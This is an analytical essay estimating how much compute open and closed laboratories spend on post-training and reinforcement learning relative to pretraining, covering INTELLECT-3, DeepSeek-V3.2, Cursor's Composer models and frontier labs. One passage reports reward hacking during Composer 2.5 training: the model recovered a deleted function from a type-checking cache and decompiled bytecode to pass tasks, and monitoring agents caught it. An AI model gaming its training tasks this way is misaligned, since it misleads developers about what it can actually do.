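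The size of the second fine-tuning stage is less clear. The data table lists all nine datasets as part of it, and two passes over them would be 441 billion tokens. But Senghaas and colleagues call this stage smaller and give it 800 steps, which would cover 26 billion tokens at the first stage's 33 million tokens per step. Two passes over only the three datasets new to this stage would be 7 billion tokens. Under either of these two lower estimates, the second stage is below about 0.3% of pretraining compute, including attention compute.

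Each reinforcement learning step used 4,096 rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens and took about 1,500 seconds on 480 GPUs, or about 200 GPU-hours. The number of steps isn't disclosed. To use a tenth as many GPU-hours as pretraining, the run would have needed about 670 steps, or a little under 12 days.

The reinforcement learning run probably lasted at least two weeks. Senghaas and colleagues describe their infrastructure as sustaining runs of several weeks on this cluster, and the whole project had two months. Two weeks would be about 800 steps and 161,000 GPU-hours. The table below assumes two weeks and includes attention compute.

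| Stage of INTELLECT-3 | FLOP | r in FLOP | GPU-hours | r in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^22 | 2.5% | 34,000 | 2.5% |
| Second fine-tuning | up to 5 × 10^21 | up to 0.3% | up to 4,000 | up to 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, if two weeks | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.7% | 161,000 | 12% |
| Total | about 6 × 10^22 | about 3.5% | about 200,000 | about 15% |

INTELLECT-3's post-training probably exceeds a tenth of its pretraining compute in GPU-hours but not in FLOP. The FLOP figure for reinforcement learning assumes that rollouts averaged 20,000 tokens. If every rollout had filled the context, two weeks of reinforcement learning would have taken 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and total post-training compute would still be about 8% of pretraining compute. A longer run would raise the total, as would rollouts that the software generated and then discarded for being too easy, too hard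 or too old.

FLOP and GPU-hours differ more here than in most runs. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the FLOP but less than a fifth of the GPU-hours. At 20,000 tokens per rollout, the reinforcement learning ran at only about 2% utilization, even with software designed to avoid waiting. Of the 60 eight-chip nodes, 44 generated rollouts and 16 computed updates. The generating nodes switched to new weights in the middle of a rollout instead of waiting for all rollouts to finish. Senghaas and colleagues report that each step took more than twice as long without this. At that slower speed, the same reinforcement learning would have had an r of over 24% in GPU-hours, with no change in FLOP.

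Choosing the problems took little compute. Prime Intellect had a model with 4 billion parameters answer each math and code problem 8 times and each science and logic problem 16 times, about 890,000 answers in all. At 10,000 tokens each, these answers take roughly 7 × 10^19 FLOP, well under 1% of the reinforcement learning compute. Writing the fine-tuning examples took much more. Generating 217 billion tokens with a model of R1's size takes at least 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but Prime Intellect could download most of the examples from public datasets.

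In Prime Intellect's tests, INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, while Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base model scored 84.6% and 61.5%. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when its training run ended.

### Why the ratios differ so much

The table below covers only reinforcement learning (RL). Developers disclosed the RL budgets, except those marked "assumed" or "limit". All other numbers are calculated.

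| Model | Starting model | Pretraining FLOP | RL budget | RL FLOP | r in FLOP | r in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Phi-4-reasoning | 8.2 × 10^23 | 90 steps of 512 rollouts | 3.9 × 10^19 | 0.005% | 0.01–0.03% |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | about 5,000 updates of 512 rollouts | 2.7 × 10^21 | 0.08% | 0.1–0.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B, cut down | 4 × 10^25 | 140,000 H100-hours | 0.25–1.0 × 10^23 | 0.06–0.25% | 0.4% |
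| INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4,096 rollouts per round; 960 rounds (limit) | up to 1.5 × 10^22 | up to 0.4% | – |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 3,800 A100-hours | 2–9 × 10^20 | 0.1–0.5% | 0.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 8,192 rollouts per step; 1,000 steps (assumed) | 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.5% | 0.9–3.4% |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax's own base | 5.2 × 10^24 | 512 H800s for three weeks | 0.5–1.8 × 10^23 | 0.9–3.5% | 6% |
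| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 1.7 × 10^24 | 200 H200-hours per step; two weeks (assumed) | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.7% | 12% |
| ProRL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 16,000 H100-hours | 0.3–1.1 × 10^22 | 2–7% | 12% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | 224 H100s for 21 days (extension only) | 2–8 × 10^22 | 2–8% | 13% |

The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, measured in FLOP, ranges from 0.005% to several percent, roughly a factor of a thousand. Training on reasoning examples from other models explains some of this range. Phi-4-reasoning-plus needed only 90 steps of reinforcement learning because it had already learned to reason from o3-mini's answers. But such examples don't always lead to a short run. INTELLECT-3 trained on 217 billion tokens of them before reinforcement learning and was still improving when the run ended, while DAPO used none and its ratio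 stayed below 0.1%.

A narrow set of tasks also keeps runs short. Phi-4-reasoning-plus trained on math alone, and Abdin and colleagues suggest that this affected its coding scores. INTELLECT-3 trained on math, code, science, logic, web research and software repair, and its agent could take up to 200 turns to fix one bug. Such tasks also need longer contexts. INTELLECT-3's context limit of 65,536 tokens allowed it to generate eight times as many tokens per rollout as DeepScaleR could in its first phase.

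The supply of useful problems can also limit a run. When Prime Intellect trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered math dataset, rewards barely rose. They improved markedly once the company kept only problems the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. As a model gets better, more problems become too easy, so a long run needs a steady supply of harder ones.

Differences in pretraining compute explain much of the remaining variation in the ratio. Llama-Nemotron Ultra used more GPU-hours than the extension of Olmo 3.1, but its ratio in GPU-hours is about thirty times lower because the Llama base took almost forty times as much compute to pretrain as the Olmo base.

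The runs with the highest ratios, measured in GPU-hours, all lasted weeks, and small groups could afford them because the models have few active parameters. At $2 per GPU-hour, ProRL cost about $32,000 and the Olmo 3.1 extension about $226,000.

### Successors in 2026

Prime Intellect said in its release announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, that it was continuing the model's training run with more agent tasks and expected further gains in a later release.

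Other open models have adopted similar training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained with two stages of reinforcement learning on AMD chips. In the first stage, generation and training overlapped, as in INTELLECT-3. In the second, each update began only after fresh rollouts had been generated. The peak 16-bit throughput of AMD's MI300X is about a third higher than the H100's, so its GPU-hours would need to be converted before being added to the table above.

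NVIDIA has moved from shrinking Meta's models to pretraining its own. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super Technical Report* presents a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, which is about the same size as INTELLECT-3. NVIDIA released both the base model and the post-trained version, so other groups can run their own reinforcement learning on the base model.

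## Open-weight bases with large post-training budgets

In most of the runs above, post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek reported exceeding a tenth with DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. In 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, used several times as much compute on its coding models, by its own figures, as the developer of the open-weight base had used for pretraining.

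### DeepSeek-V3.2: more than a tenth of pretraining

The post-training DeepSeek listed for R1 used 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports "a post-training computational budget exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost" for R1's successor. DeepSeek names too little post-training compute as one of three reasons open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks. The paper doesn't break the budget down into rollouts or GPU-hours, or define "cost".

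The 10% could refer to GPU-hours, money or FLOP. GPU-hours and money give the same ratio, because DeepSeek prices every H800 hour at $2. The table converts the 10% under each reading, using V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and a utilization of 5–20% for post-training. The converted figures are all minimums.

| Meaning of "cost" | GPU-hours | Rental cost | FLOP | r in FLOP |
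|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours or money | 266,000 | $533,000 | 0.5–1.9 × 10^23 | 1.4–5.8% |
| FLOP | 0.46–1.9 million | $0.9–3.7 million | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10% |

If DeepSeek meant GPU-hours, the budget was at least 1.8 times the total for R1-Zero and R1. If it meant FLOP, the budget was at least 16 times theirs, and the model would have generated about 1.1 trillion rollout tokens at k = 8. The GPU-hours reading is more likely because DeepSeek stated the costs of V3 and R1 in GPU-hours and dollars. Under the FLOP reading, post-training would also have taken between 17% and 70% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, which DeepSeek would be unlikely to describe as "exceeding 10%".

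The denominator is also slightly uncertain. DeepSeek built V3.2 from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, not directly from V3-Base, and continued pretraining on another 943.7 billion tokens, mainly to adapt the model to a new attention mechanism. This took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6.4% of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek calls this stage continued pretraining and lists post-training separately, so the 10% presumably excludes this stage. Adding it and V3's long-context extension to the denominator would raise the minimum from 266,000 to about 295,000 GPU-hours.

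The new mechanism also reduces the compute needed for long rollouts. A small component called the indexer scores all earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them, and the main attention processes only those. Epoch AI estimates that attention in V3 takes as much compute as the rest of the model at about 5,000 tokens of context. With 2,048 selected tokens, the main attention should add only about 40% to the rest of the model's compute, however long the rollout gets. The indexer still processes the whole context, but it does far less arithmetic per token than the main attention does.

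Part of the budget probably went into models that DeepSeek never released. The company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of six areas, such as mathematics, programming and agentic search. These models then generated training examples for the final model, which also went through "thousands of steps" of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports the 10% figure for the whole training framework, which suggests that it includes the specialists. If the 266,000 GPU-hours were divided equally among the six specialists and the final model, each would get 38,000, close to the 41,000 that DeepSeek listed for R1's own training.

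The step count also supports this. At R1-Zero's rate of just under 10 GPU-hours per step, 266,000 GPU-hours would cover about 27,000 steps. The final run was apparently shorter than that, so either its steps were much larger than R1-Zero's or training the specialists used most of the budget. The model also had more to train on, since DeepSeek generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for agent training alone.

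### Keeping longer runs stable

More reinforcement learning only helps if training doesn't break down partway through. A common cause of breakdown is a mismatch between the model that wrote a rollout and the model that learns from it. DeepSeek uses each large batch of rollouts for several updates, so the weights have already changed by the time the software reaches the last part of the batch. The inference software also calculates slightly different token probabilities from the training software, even when the weights are identical. DeepSeek describes four corrections to GRPO:

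- The software skips a below-average rollout if the model's probabilities for it have shifted too far since generation. Above-average rollouts always stay in.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny numerical differences can send the same token to different experts in generation and in training. DeepSeek records the experts used in generation and uses the same ones for the update.
- During generation, the model samples only from the more probable tokens. DeepSeek now leaves out the same improbable tokens when it computes the update.
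- The old formula for the penalty on drifting from the reference copy could give enormous weight to tokens that the model had come to consider much less likely than the reference copy did. DeepSeek corrected the formula to remove this bias.

DeepSeek calls the second correction crucial, but it had already been using it since DeepSeek-V3-0324. Two of the corrections also affect the compute count. Skipped rollouts still add to generation compute. DeepSeek also found that training on mathematics sometimes worked better without a drift penalty, and in those cases there is no reference pass to count.

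The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes some of the same problems at Cursor. Cursor's software also replays the expert choices from generation, but replaces any that the training software rates as implausible. Both companies dropped the division by the standard deviation from GRPO's advantage formula, in Cursor's case because it magnifies trivial differences between answers when all the answers to a problem are equally correct. Cursor's training was also sensitive to rounding, and diverged after roughly a hundred steps when its 4-bit arithmetic used a fast approximate form of division.

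### The pretraining of Kimi K2.5

Cursor built its two latest coding models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. We need to know the compute used to train K2.5 to convert Cursor's claims into FLOP.

Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5 in two long stages. The first used 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and produced Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot then continued training K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text, images and video, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and finished with two long-context stages of 500 billion and 200 billion tokens.

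| Stage | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 2.98 × 10^24 |
| Joint text and vision training | 15 trillion | 2.88 × 10^24 |
| Long-context stages | 0.7 trillion | 0.13 × 10^24 |
| Total | 31.2 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 |

Without the long-context stages, training the base took 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot also trained the image encoder separately on a trillion tokens, but the encoder is so small that this adds less than 0.1%.

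### Cursor's claims as ratios

Cursor announced Composer 1.5 on February 9, 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company scaled reinforcement learning "20x further" than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and used more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model, which puts r above 1. If nearly all of the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning and the total only just exceeded pretraining compute, r for Composer 1 would have been about 0.05.

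The announcement doesn't name the base, so r can't be converted into FLOP. Post-training would have taken more than 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP with a base like GLM-4.5-Air, or more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with one like DeepSeek-V3. The base can't be Kimi K2.5, which came out in January, because Composer 1 came out a few months before February.

Cursor didn't name the base of Composer 2 at its launch on March 19 either. Within hours, a developer found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in responses from Cursor's servers (Financial Express, *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*). Cofounder Aman Sanger then admitted that leaving out the base had been a mistake. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute (quoted in full in The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running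 AI coding tasks*, 2026).

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) paraphrases Robinson differently, attributing a quarter of the *pretraining* to Moonshot's base model. Taken literally, that would mean Cursor continued pretraining on about 94 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used, before any reinforcement learning. Robinson referred to all the compute in the final model, which is more believable.

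For Composer 2.5, released on May 18, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the share of "additional training and RL" at 85%. The ratio of further training to base pretraining follows directly from the shares:

Composer 2: 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

Composer 2.5: 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7

Robinson's figure is approximate. A share of 20% for the base would give a ratio of 4, and 30% would give 2.3. The last column of the table assumes that Cursor's shares refer to FLOP.

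| Model | Release | Base pretraining, FLOP | Ratio claimed | Further training, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | over 0.1 | at least 0.5–3.3 × 10^23 |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | base not named | over 1 | unknown |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 6.0 × 10^24 | about 3 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 6.0 × 10^24 | about 5.7 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

If these figures are right, Cursor did more training on Kimi K2.5 than Moonshot did, and the two Composer models took 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Those totals matter for the legal thresholds discussed later.

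A Cursor chart described in BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* supports the figure for the base. It divides the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and K2.5, at 7.5% each. The token counts give almost the same split, with 2.98 × 10^24 FLOP for K2 and 3.01 × 10^24 for the later stages, so Cursor seems to have counted both as part of the base. FLOP is a likely unit for the chart, because token counts and active parameters are the easiest public data to calculate such shares from. But the split would also be equal in GPU-hours if Moonshot ran both stages at the same efficiency, so the chart doesn't establish which unit Cursor used.

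### Could Cursor have done that much training?

The claims are Cursor's own, and it has not published total steps, tokens or GPU-hours. The time available gives a rough test. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, so unless Cursor got the weights early, it had at most 11 weeks before launching Composer 2. Performing 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 11 weeks would require an average of 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

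The *Composer 2 Technical Report* names Nvidia's B300 as the chip for continued pretraining. If each chip can perform 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, Cursor would have needed about 1,700 chips at 35% utilization, or 12,000 at 5%, running for all 11 weeks. That is 3.2 million to 22 million GPU-hours, or $16 million to $111 million at an assumed $5 per hour. The Indian Express reports that Cursor raised $2.3 billion in 2025 and reportedly had annualized revenue above $2 billion, so it could have paid for this.

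Composer 2.5 gives a similar result. Its 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, spread from the start of January to its launch, averages 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Cursor could therefore have raised its share from about 75% to 85% without a bigger cluster, provided the Composer 2.5 total includes training already done for Composer 2. Otherwise, Cursor had only two months and would have needed to train more than twice as fast.

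Hardware and money don't rule out the claims. The number of tokens is harder to explain and depends on how Cursor divided the compute between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### How much was reinforcement learning?

Cursor trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 in three stages. It first continued pretraining on a large, code-heavy dataset, mostly with sequences of 32,000 tokens and then with longer ones. It then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks, and finally used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. In a forum post, Cursor says that Composer 2.5 also includes continued pretraining by Cursor. The ratios of 3 and 5.7 cover all of this training, so they aren't strict values of r, which would separate continued pretraining by another company from post-training.

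An experiment on a smaller Qwen model supported Cursor's decision to use a lot of compute for continued pretraining. Cursor trained versions of the model with three different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning run. The checkpoints that predicted code better also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent.

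Cursor has not disclosed how it split Composer 2's training compute between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. The table shows three possible splits, assuming Cursor's training took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses k = 8 for reinforcement learning and k = 6 for continued pretraining, and leaves out attention. The strict r in the last column counts only reinforcement learning in the numerator and adds continued pretraining to the denominator.

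| Share of reinforcement learning | Rollout tokens | Continued pretraining tokens | RL / base pretraining | Strict r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 trillion | 84 trillion | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 35 trillion | 47 trillion | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 63 trillion | 9 trillion | 2.7 | 2.1 |

In the first case, Cursor would have trained on almost three times as many tokens as Moonshot did, most of them code. In the third, the model would have generated twice as many tokens in reinforcement learning as Moonshot used for all its pretraining. For comparison, the DeepSeek-V3.2 budget corresponds to about 1.1 trillion rollout tokens even if its 10% figure refers to FLOP.

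Some details of the Composer 2 run suggest that the third case is unlikely. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice. If rollouts averaged 100,000 tokens, with 16 per problem, the 35 trillion rollout tokens in the middle row would require about 22 million different problems, and the 63 trillion in the last row about 39 million. Counting attention compute would reduce these numbers, since Kimi K2.5 uses the same type of attention as DeepSeek-V3, which could easily raise the FLOP per token fourfold at this length. The middle row would still need more than five million problems, and the last almost ten million.

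The number of simulated environments is less of a constraint. Each of Cursor's clusters can run hundreds of thousands at once. If 200,000 environments ran hour-long rollouts continuously for 11 weeks, they would produce 370 million rollouts, or 37 trillion tokens. The platform also serves Cursor's customers, so the capacity available for training was probably lower.

The identifier that revealed Composer 2's base includes "s515", which could mean step 515 of the reinforcement learning run, although Cursor hasn't confirmed this. If so, and if half of Cursor's compute went into those 515 steps, each step took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly as much as all of R1-Zero's and R1's post-training. If only a tenth of Cursor's compute went into them, each step would still cover about 14 billion rollout tokens, ignoring the compute used by attention. Either the steps were extraordinarily large, or reinforcement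 learning took a fairly small share of the compute, or the number means something else.

The shares could also refer to GPU time or money. If both companies used the same chips and all the further training was reinforcement learning, a ratio of 3 in GPU-hours would be about 0.4 to 1.7 in FLOP, given 35% utilization in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. But the chips may have differed. A B300 performs several times as many operations per hour as an H800, and Cursor ran part of its reinforcement learning in 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster still, so one GPU-hour at Cursor may have covered much more training than one at Moonshot.

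It's also unclear whether Cursor counted discarded rollouts and trial runs. Robinson's phrase "the compute spent on the final model" suggests that it left out experiments, but the phrase comes from a social media post and isn't an accounting definition. On this evidence, it's plausible that Cursor put more compute into Composer 2 than Moonshot put into the base. The post-training share of that compute is unknown, so a strict r could be anywhere from below 0.1 to about 2.

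### What the extra compute paid for

Cursor gives more detail about the kind of training it added for Composer 2.5 than about the amount. During reinforcement learning, the model began solving most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rewrite it and pass the original tests.

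Some of this effort went into stopping the model from cheating. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an API. Cursor used monitoring agents to find such cases, and a count of rollouts and updates would miss the compute those agents used.

Rollouts could span hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with a limit of 65,536 for R1-Zero. A single reward for such a long rollout gives little information about which actions helped or hurt. Cursor therefore inserted a short hint where the model had made a mistake, such as a list of available tools after it called one that didn't exist. Cursor then trained the model to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to those with it. This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher. It needs an additional forward pass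 only for the turns with hints, so it probably adds little to total compute.

Cursor also continues training after release, using rewards from real user sessions, and can ship an improved checkpoint several times a day. This training adds only the 6 FLOP per parameter per token for the update, rather than the usual 8, because Cursor would have generated the responses for its customers anyway. Post-training compute keeps growing while the product is in use, so any value of r for such a model applies only to a particular date.

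### Closed products on open bases

Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, but Composer 2.5 is available only through Cursor's products and subscriptions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. So Composer 2 and 2.5 are not open reasoning models. They show how much compute another company can add to an open model, but outsiders can't examine the weights or rerun any part of the training.

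In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had access to K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform as part of an authorized commercial partnership. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor did both "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" but did not say how much of each. When choosing a base model, Cursor compared K2.5 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on coding knowledge, keeping track of changes to a file, and how well each predicted Cursor's own code.

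Cursor's starting point may already have included a good deal of reinforcement learning. Moonshot published the post-trained checkpoint of K2.5, so unless it gave Cursor an earlier one, Cursor built on weights that already included Moonshot's post-training. INTELLECT-2 similarly started from QwQ, which had already been post-trained. If the base's 15% or 25% covers only pretraining, Cursor's shares are slightly too high.

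Moonshot's post-training compute is hard to measure. *Kimi K2.5* plots scores on four vision benchmarks against reinforcement learning FLOP, and all four rise, but the horizontal axis has no numbers. Compute must also be counted differently when Moonshot trains a main agent to divide a task among several sub-agents, because the sub-agents' weights stay fixed. Their tokens take 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and aren't used in the update, while the main agent's tokens take the usual 8. If sub-agents of the same size write nine tenths of the text, the average is only 2.6 FLOP per parameter per token, but the total is 26 FLOP per parameter for each token the main agent learns from. Moonshot reduced this compute by first training the main agent with smaller sub-agents.

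In July 2026, Moonshot followed K2.5 with *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Each rollout token takes more than three times as many FLOP as with K2.5, excluding attention. Repeating Cursor's approach on K3 would therefore take more compute, though the larger base doesn't by itself raise r. Generating and training on 7 trillion rollout tokens, as in the first case for Composer 2, would take 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP with K3, about as much as K2.5's pretraining.

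In May, Cursor announced with SpaceXAI that it was training its own base, a much larger model, from scratch with "10x more total compute". That would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP if the comparison is with Composer 2.5 and the 85% refers to FLOP.

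## Reinforcement learning budgets at closed frontier laboratories

Closed laboratories publish even less than Cursor, which gave the base model's share of total compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have not published a FLOP count for the reinforcement learning of their main models, so outsiders have to estimate it from executives' remarks, unlabeled charts and partial hardware figures.

| Date | Evidence | Grade |
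|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive calls RL spending small at all companies | Insider's statement, no model named |
| April 2025 | OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1 | Inferred from a chart |
| July 2025 | xAI ran Grok 4's RL "at pretraining scale" | Disclosed, without a unit |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total | Estimated by outsiders |
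| August 2025 | GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total | Estimated by outsiders |
| August 2026 | OpenAI held back and then restarted its largest planned RL run | Disclosed, without a size |
| September 2026 | OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs | Disclosed, without a duration or a split |

### Amodei's figures from January 2025

Shortly after R1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay about DeepSeek that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players", a remark that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were quickly scaling up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

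DeepSeek's later figures fit Amodei's description, since R1-Zero's run cost $202,000 at rental prices. But Amodei didn't connect his numbers to any model, and he could only guess what other companies spent. His remark is better evidence about Anthropic, whose budget he knew and whose RL spending was apparently also still small at the start of 2025.

Epoch AI converted the larger sums into FLOP using the cost of DeepSeek-V3, about $6 million for 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, $200 million buys 10^26 FLOP. This assumes that reinforcement learning (RL) uses chips as efficiently as pretraining. At the 5–20% utilization that Denain and Wu assume for RL, and $2 per H800-hour, $200 million buys only 1.8 × 10^25 to 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still 5 to 20 times V3's pretraining compute.

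### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's livestream for o3 included a chart of AIME scores against training compute. The final version of o3 appears at ten times the compute of o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis covered.

Epoch AI concludes that the chart's compute axis almost certainly covers reasoning training only. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scored around 25% on AIME. If the axis showed total compute, and o3 took about as much as the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4o, that early o1 would have taken 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fortieth of the pretraining compute of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model behind DeepScaleR. A model trained with so little compute would solve hardly any AIME problems. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 from pretraining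 runs that had barely begun, for no obvious reason.

This reasoning is convincing, but the chart shows only the relative increase from o1 to o3, not the absolute amount of compute. OpenAI also hasn't said whether its compute figure includes judges, discarded rollouts or trial runs.

Epoch AI's baseline for o1 was its R1 estimate, and replacing that with DeepSeek's disclosed figures makes a great difference for o3:

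| Baseline for o1 | o1's RL, FLOP | o3's RL, FLOP | r for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's R1 estimate | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 | 16% |
| R1-Zero and R1 from DeepSeek's disclosures | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^23 | 0.5% |

The last column assumes that o3's base model is GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports. The true figure could fall outside both rows. Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably larger than R1, because it costs much more to run, and a larger model needs more FLOP per rollout token. OpenAI may also have trained more or less efficiently than DeepSeek.

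Epoch AI's second reason for placing o1 and o3 fairly close to the largest training runs was that two reasoning models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, seemed to have used more than 10^23 FLOP in their reasoning training. Neither example now supports a large RL budget for o1, because R1 used about a fifth of 10^23 FLOP, even with R1-Zero included, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra reaches that figure only at the top of the usual utilization range.

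### What "pretraining scale" meant for Grok 4

A chart shown at xAI's Grok 4 launch depicted reinforcement learning (RL) as close to the size of pretraining. The written announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before. A different chart in the announcement plots accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, as training proceeds, but its horizontal axis is labeled only "Compute", with no unit. "Pretraining scale" could therefore refer to FLOP, GPU-hours, or the size of the cluster.

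Other accounts of the launch use different comparisons. Stephanie Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for Grok 3's. According to R&D World, cofounder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model, though he could not have known how much rivals had used. Elon Musk claimed "100 times more training than Grok 2". Epoch AI lists 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 2, so Musk's claim implies 3 × 10^27 FLOP. At 35% utilization, 200,000 H100s would take about 500 days to perform that much computation.

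Time also limits what the launch chart can have meant. Epoch AI lists 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3. Reinforcement learning of the same size would have kept all 200,000 chips busy for about four and a half months at 20% utilization, or 18 months at 5%. Grok 4 came out five months after Grok 3. Equal FLOP would therefore have required unusually efficient RL on the full cluster for almost the entire time. (xAI does claim a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of its training, but doesn't describe the starting point.)

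Equal GPU-hours for RL and pretraining are much more plausible. If pretraining ran at 35% utilization and RL at 5–20%, equal GPU-hours would put r at 14% to 57% when measured in FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of this was reinforcement learning, the RL cost about $245 million and took 2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI's full cluster could have done that much RL in 26 days. xAI would then have reached the "hundreds of millions" Amodei predicted six months after his essay.

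However, an even split is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3. If Grok 4's pretraining also took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, it would need more than the 123 million H100-hours an even split allows, even at full 16-bit speed. With 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization, pretraining would take about 180 million hours and leave 64 million for RL. That would put r at about 35% in GPU-hours, and RL at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI based its hours on public xAI statements that it calls "often vague", so they aren't reliable enough to determine which reading of "pretraining scale" is right.

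### GPT-5 and the smaller pretraining run

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that its reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much compute as its pretraining, and arrives at a median of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for both together. The parts of the estimate follow from:

C_total = C_pre × (1 + r)

The geometric mean of 0.1 and 2 is about 0.45. With r at that value, a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining. In the table, pretraining compute stays at this level and only r changes.

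| Assumed r | Pretraining, FLOP | RL, FLOP | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 200% | 3.5 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

RL compute varies twentyfold across the table, while total compute varies less than threefold. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to GPT-5's total compute but provides almost no information about r, which is an assumed input.

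The implied pretraining figure is close to Epoch AI's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, which SemiAnalysis says is also the base of the GPT-5 series. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the agreement provides only limited support for the implied figure.

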